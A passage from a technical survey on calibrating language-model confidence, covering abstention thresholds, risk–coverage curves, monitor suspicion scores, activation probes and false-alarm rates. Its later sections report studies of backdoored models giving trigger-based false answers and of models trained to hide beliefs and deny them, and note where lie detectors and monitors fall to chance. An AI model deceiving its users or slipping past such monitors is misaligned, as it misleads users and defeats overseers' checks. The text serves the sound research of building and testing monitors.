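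In each case the models have the same hidden-state width and the same limit on the rank of the output layer, so neither can explain why some are calibrated and others are not. The architecture is therefore not the main cause of the calibration lost in post-training. It could still contribute to the calibration error that remains after the best training, and it may affect how post-training reduces calibration, for instance through the entropy neurons.

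The inference is strongest for the probabilities of a few leading tokens, such as answer letters, "Yes" and "No", or the two reserved tokens, where the output layer restricts the model least. None of the comparisons tested whether changing the objective also corrects the probabilities of unlikely tokens or the split of probability between related words such as "Paris" and "Germany". The evidence for an architectural error is stronger in those cases.

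## Using token probabilities for abstention and monitoring

A developer can use a miscalibrated token probability without knowing what distorted it. To decide whether a system should show an answer, the developer needs to know how often answers with that probability are right and how bad a mistake would be.

### When to abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

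$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. For a penalty of $c$ points, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that benchmarks state a threshold $t$ in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake, so that a model can guess only when the expected score is positive.

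A model that isn't given a threshold may use a very different one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was allowed to abstain on any question, and it tended to answer unless its confidence was below 38.6%. By the formula above, that makes sense only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about 0.63 points. When the instructions set a threshold, the model abstained more often as the threshold rose.

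The rule also requires a calibrated score. An answer with a score of 0.9 seems to be worth $5 \times 0.9 - 4 = 0.5$ points, but if only 70% of answers with that score are right, each loses 0.5 points on average.

Labelled data can repair this. The developer checks a sample of answers, finds that a score of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of 70%, and replaces 0.9 with 0.7. The system then abstains and stops losing points. Whether it can also earn any depends on the ranking. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, and both give half their answers a score of 0.95 and the other half 0.85:

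| | Model with good ranking | Model with no ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Right among 50 answers scored 0.95 | 45 | 35 |
| Right among 50 answers scored 0.85 | 25 | 35 |
| Points if the system trusts the scores | −50 | −50 |
| Recalibrated scores | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Points after recalibration | 25 | 0 |

After recalibration, the first model answers 50 questions and the second answers none. Further rescaling can't help the second model, so it needs a different score.

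The estimate of accuracy must also be based on enough labelled answers to be useful. If 80 of 100 answers near the threshold are right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 answers at the same accuracy, it is about 2.5 points.

Another option is to train the model to abstain by itself. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that the average logprob over an answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with 1 billion parameters. Using this score in place of correctness labels, the researchers fine-tuned the model to reply "I'm not sure" to questions on which its confidence had been low, and to keep its own answers to the rest. The method is inexpensive, but the model also learns to keep wrong answers that it gave with high confidence.

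### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows risk and coverage at every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The six invented answers used earlier to explain calibration can serve as an example. From most to least confident, they were right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong.

| Answers given | Coverage | Risk | Points if a mistake costs 4 | Points if a mistake costs 0.5 |
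|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| A–B | 33% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| A–C | 50% | 33% | −2 | 1.5 |
| A–D | 67% | 25% | −1 | 2.5 |
| A–E | 83% | 40% | −5 | 2 |
| A–F | 100% | 50% | −9 | 1.5 |

The system should give two answers under the higher penalty and four under the lower one. A score unrelated to correctness would have a risk of about 50% at every coverage level.

The curves of two scores can cross, so one may be better for a system that answers nearly everything and the other for a system that answers only the safest questions. AUROC hides this. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, consider a reviewer who checks the least confident fraction $m$ of all answers and thereby catches a share $R_m$ of the errors. If the overall error rate is $\pi$, then

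$$\int_0^1 R_m\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

AUROC therefore depends on the average over all review budgets. It gives a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, although few organizations could afford to have people check 80% of a model's answers.

### Scores that take only a few values

A threshold can separate answers only if their scores differ. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, ACL 2026) compared five ways to measure confidence. Qwen3-32B classified film reviews by sentiment, once with two labels and once with five, and sorted product search results and questions into categories.

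On the two-label reviews, the model's stated confidence took only eight different values, and it was exactly 95% for more than half of the classifications. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of classifications gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. A developer who wanted at least 98% would have to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

Confidence scores with few distinct values can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected, which is the risk–coverage curve with both axes reversed, and report the area under it. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the system rejects everything. If all answers have the same score, the system can only keep them all or reject them all. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives a classifier with 65% accuracy an area of 0.825, even though its confidence score is useless.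 A stepped line, which counts only thresholds that exist, gives 0.65.

The table shows averages over the four datasets. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
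| Stated confidence, asking for the two best guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four sampled labels | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence weighted by token probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | – | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | – | 0.652 | 1.0 |

Agreement among four samples drops from first to last of the five methods when the researchers use steps to calculate the area under the curve. Token probability keeps its area because it takes many values. Random numbers had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than four of the five methods, so choosing a score by ECE alone would be a mistake.

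The sixth row is the researchers' own method, which replaces each stated digit with an average over the digits the model might have written:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\;P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\;P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose a model writes "95". If it gave the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the tens contribute 88. If it then gave the units digit 5 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1, the units contribute 4.5, for an expected value of 92.5. The calculation treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. It uses this approximation because an API reports the units digit's distribution only for the tens digit the model chose. The method needs a tokenizer that gives each digit its own token.

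On the two-label reviews, this raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and the system had to reject only 28.1% of the classifications to reach 98% accuracy. AUROC rose by just 0.009 on average, so most of the benefit seems to come from having more thresholds to choose from.

When the researchers let the model reason before it answered, the AUROC of the label's token probability fell to 0.529, close to chance, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.659. This fits the earlier finding that a label written after reasoning mostly repeats a conclusion the model has reached.

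### The same answer under a different prompt

Whether token probability or stated confidence works better also depends on how one measures them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Then they kept the answer, the stated confidence and the judgement of correctness fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts.

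After the original prompt, the token score averaged 0.732 and ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.757. When the same answers followed the bare question, the score averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568. Stated confidence was between the two, with an AUROC of 0.702. The token score ranked answers better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the same shift appeared in larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

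The instruction accounted for most of the difference. When the prompt asked only for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, token probability had a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence. The instruction likely mattered because chat models often answer a bare question in a full sentence, so they assign a short answer low probability even when it is right.

Other choices mattered too. The table shows how much each one changed the difference in calibration error between stated confidence and token probability:

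| Choice | Measured after the bare question | Measured after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Strict or lenient rule for counting an answer as right | 0.181 | 0.005 |
| First token only, or the length-corrected probability of the whole answer | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| The dataset's reference answer, or the model's own answer | 0.054 | 0.224 |
| Method of estimating the calibration error | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 |

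Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed this difference by 0.287, more than any choice in the table did. The context mattered much less for multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where it never changed which score ranked answers better.

An abstention threshold fitted under one prompt can be far off under another. Under the original prompt, answers the model had written with that prompt scored 0.187 higher than answers it had written to the same questions under a different instruction. A threshold based on a model's own answers would therefore be too strict when a system checks answers from another source.

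Stated confidence was also a weak check on such answers. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. On trivia questions, a correct answer in the dataset's standard spelling received 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative spelling.

A confidence score can do well on standard metrics even if it ignores the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score that reflects only how hard each question is. It was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83, yet it gave every answer to a question the same confidence. Such a score is acceptable for deciding which questions to skip but useless for choosing between two candidate answers. Most of the ten real methods they tested on 11 models gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings.

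### Yes and no as a suspicion score

In oversight, a token probability can also measure suspicion. A second model, the monitor, reads a conversation or an agent's actions and answers a question such as "Is this harmful?" The suspicion score is the share of probability on "yes":

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, work similarly. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of the first token, "safe" or "unsafe", as the score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the likelihoods of two prewritten verdicts, because models often refused to judge sensitive conversations.

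The score loses its value if the monitor has already stated its conclusion in written reasoning. For this reason, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) could not use token probabilities to determine whether a judge model had considered a verdict it did not give. Developers can get a graded score from a reasoning monitor by asking it for a number or by sampling several verdicts.

A strong classifier can still be badly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at distinguishing safe from unsafe text, but their confidence was less reliable. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, had the lowest average calibration error and made substantially fewer wrong decisions with over 90% confidence than Qwen3Guard.

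### Comparison with hidden-state probes

Gulati and Wunder tested whether a probe could do better than the yes/no score. Three models solved grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH, then judged their own solutions. The researchers recorded the probability of "yes, this is correct" and used labelled solutions to train a probe on the network's internal vectors at the same position.

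| Model and problems | Wrong answers | AUROC, yes/no | AUROC, probe | Errors caught in a 5% review, yes/no | Errors caught in a 5% review, probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26% | 49% | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 31% | 40% | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12% | 23% | 0.757 |
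| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20% | 25% | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 16% | 17% | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8% | 10% | 0.595 |

For Qwen on GSM8K, the two AUROCs did not differ significantly, but the probe caught nine percentage points more of the errors. The gains in the bottom rows are small partly because, when 49% of the answers are wrong, reviewing 5% of them can catch at most about 10% of the errors. The probe reached that limit.

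The last column shows how well each probe worked on the set of problems it wasn't trained on. It always ranked answers worse than a probe trained on that set, and it beat the yes/no score in only one of six cases. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and maximum response length, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop. A probe is the better choice if a developer has labelled cases from the task; otherwise the yes/no score is safer.

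Results for other kinds of monitoring are mixed. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that probes usually agreed with experts' ratings of summaries better than the judge model's reported scores did. McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55% of the serious ones, and their best probe caught 43%. But the probe needed about a millionth of the computation, because it reused vectors the monitored model had already computed. Using the probe on every conversation and a language model on the uncertain ones worked better than using either alone with the same amount of computation.

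### False alarms at scale

A false-alarm rate of 1%, which is low in a benchmark, is high in a deployed system. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 55% of them and flags 1% of the harmless ones produces 55 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one in 18,000 harmless conversations.

Low false-alarm rates are hard to set when a model states its score as a number. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses language models to rate each part of a conversation from 0 to 100, and notes that ties can make a target rate unreachable. If 0.5% of harmless conversations score above 80 and another 3% score exactly 80, a developer can choose a false-alarm rate of 0.5% or 3.5%, but not 1%. Using the probability of a yes/no answer as the score produces far fewer ties.

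False alarms are more likely in longer sessions. Suppose a system calls for human review whenever an agent's confidence drops below a threshold, and this happens by chance at 0.1% of steps. If the steps are independent, a harmless session of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, the rate per step must be about 0.001%. The cyber-misuse study therefore set its thresholds for whole interactions.

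Drops in token probability are especially prone to false alarms because they often occur where the model could choose among several wordings. Reviewing a fixed share of answers keeps the workload constant, but many of the reviewed answers will still be correct. In Gulati and Wunder's test of Gemma on GSM8K, a 5% review covered 66 of 1,319 answers. Of the 66 answers chosen by the yes/no score, 45 were correct, compared with 27 of the 66 chosen by the probe.

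Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because nobody reviews most of the conversations a monitor doesn't flag. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic.

A good detector also doesn't guarantee a good intervention. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could still make agents less successful. This can happen when interruptions disrupt good work more than they prevent bad work.

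A trained monitor can also use token probabilities. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that reads the probability distributions from the start of a response and estimates the chance that the rest will be unsafe. The model is trained to predict the share of many sampled continuations that turned out unsafe. Its average calibration error was 71.9% lower than the best alternative's. The probabilities are evidence about how the response will continue, and the guard model learns what they imply about safety.

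### Confidence without honesty

Low uncertainty does not show that a response is honest or safe. Token probabilities depend on the whole context as well as on the model's training. If a hidden instruction says to name Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that follows it will give "Sydney" a probability near 1, even if it would otherwise answer "Canberra". A model that complies with a harmful request can likewise give every step of its answer a high probability, because the correct steps are predictable.

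In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested whether several confidence scores could identify deception. They gave models scenarios with incentives to mislead, and another model labelled the deceptive responses after reading the reasoning and the answer. They also asked each model how likely its answer was to be true. For Qwen3-32B, a low stated belief identified deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864 on two benchmarks. The average token probability of the response was a weaker signal than stated belief for both of the main models they compared.

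Stated belief failed to identify false answers that models had been trained to give. Asad and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the message contained a trigger, such as a female name. With that trigger, a Qwen model reported an average belief of 0.866 in its false answers. Stated belief, willingness to defend the answer and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. The models may have come to treat the false answers as true, in which case they were not lying, but a user would still have received a false answer given with high confidence.

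In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute studied models that more clearly knew the truth. They trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour that still appeared in the models' written reasoning. For instance, one model assumed the user was a woman and used feminine grammar in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender.

One of their lie detectors used token probabilities. After a possible lie, the researchers asked the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions, and the detector checked the logprobs of "yes" and "no" for a pattern. The median AUROC was 0.93 when a prompt told the model to lie. It was 0.62 for models trained to conceal something, and at the chosen threshold the detector did no better than chance. The two hidden-state probes fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75. A monitor that read the models' reasoning did best, but the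 researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed, which favoured that monitor.

### Checks before relying on a score

The evidence supports several checks for anyone who wants to act on a token probability:

- Score the whole answer under the exact prompt that produced it. For a one-word verdict, add up all spellings and record how much probability falls on other tokens.
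- Label several hundred cases from the task itself. Choose the threshold on one part of them and measure risk and coverage on the rest.
- Compare token probability with stated confidence, and with a probe if the hidden states are available, at the coverage or review budget the system will use.
- Test false alarms on enough harmless cases. Even 3,000 cases without an alarm show only that the true rate is probably below 0.1%.
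- After deployment, have people check a random sample of the answers that the system accepted, since confident errors would otherwise go unnoticed.
- Keep the labelled cases and run them again after any change of model, numerical precision, prompt or response length. If accuracy above the threshold has changed, fit the threshold again. If the ranking has become worse, look for another score.
- Use separate tests for deception and harmful behaviour, including cases in which the model is confident.
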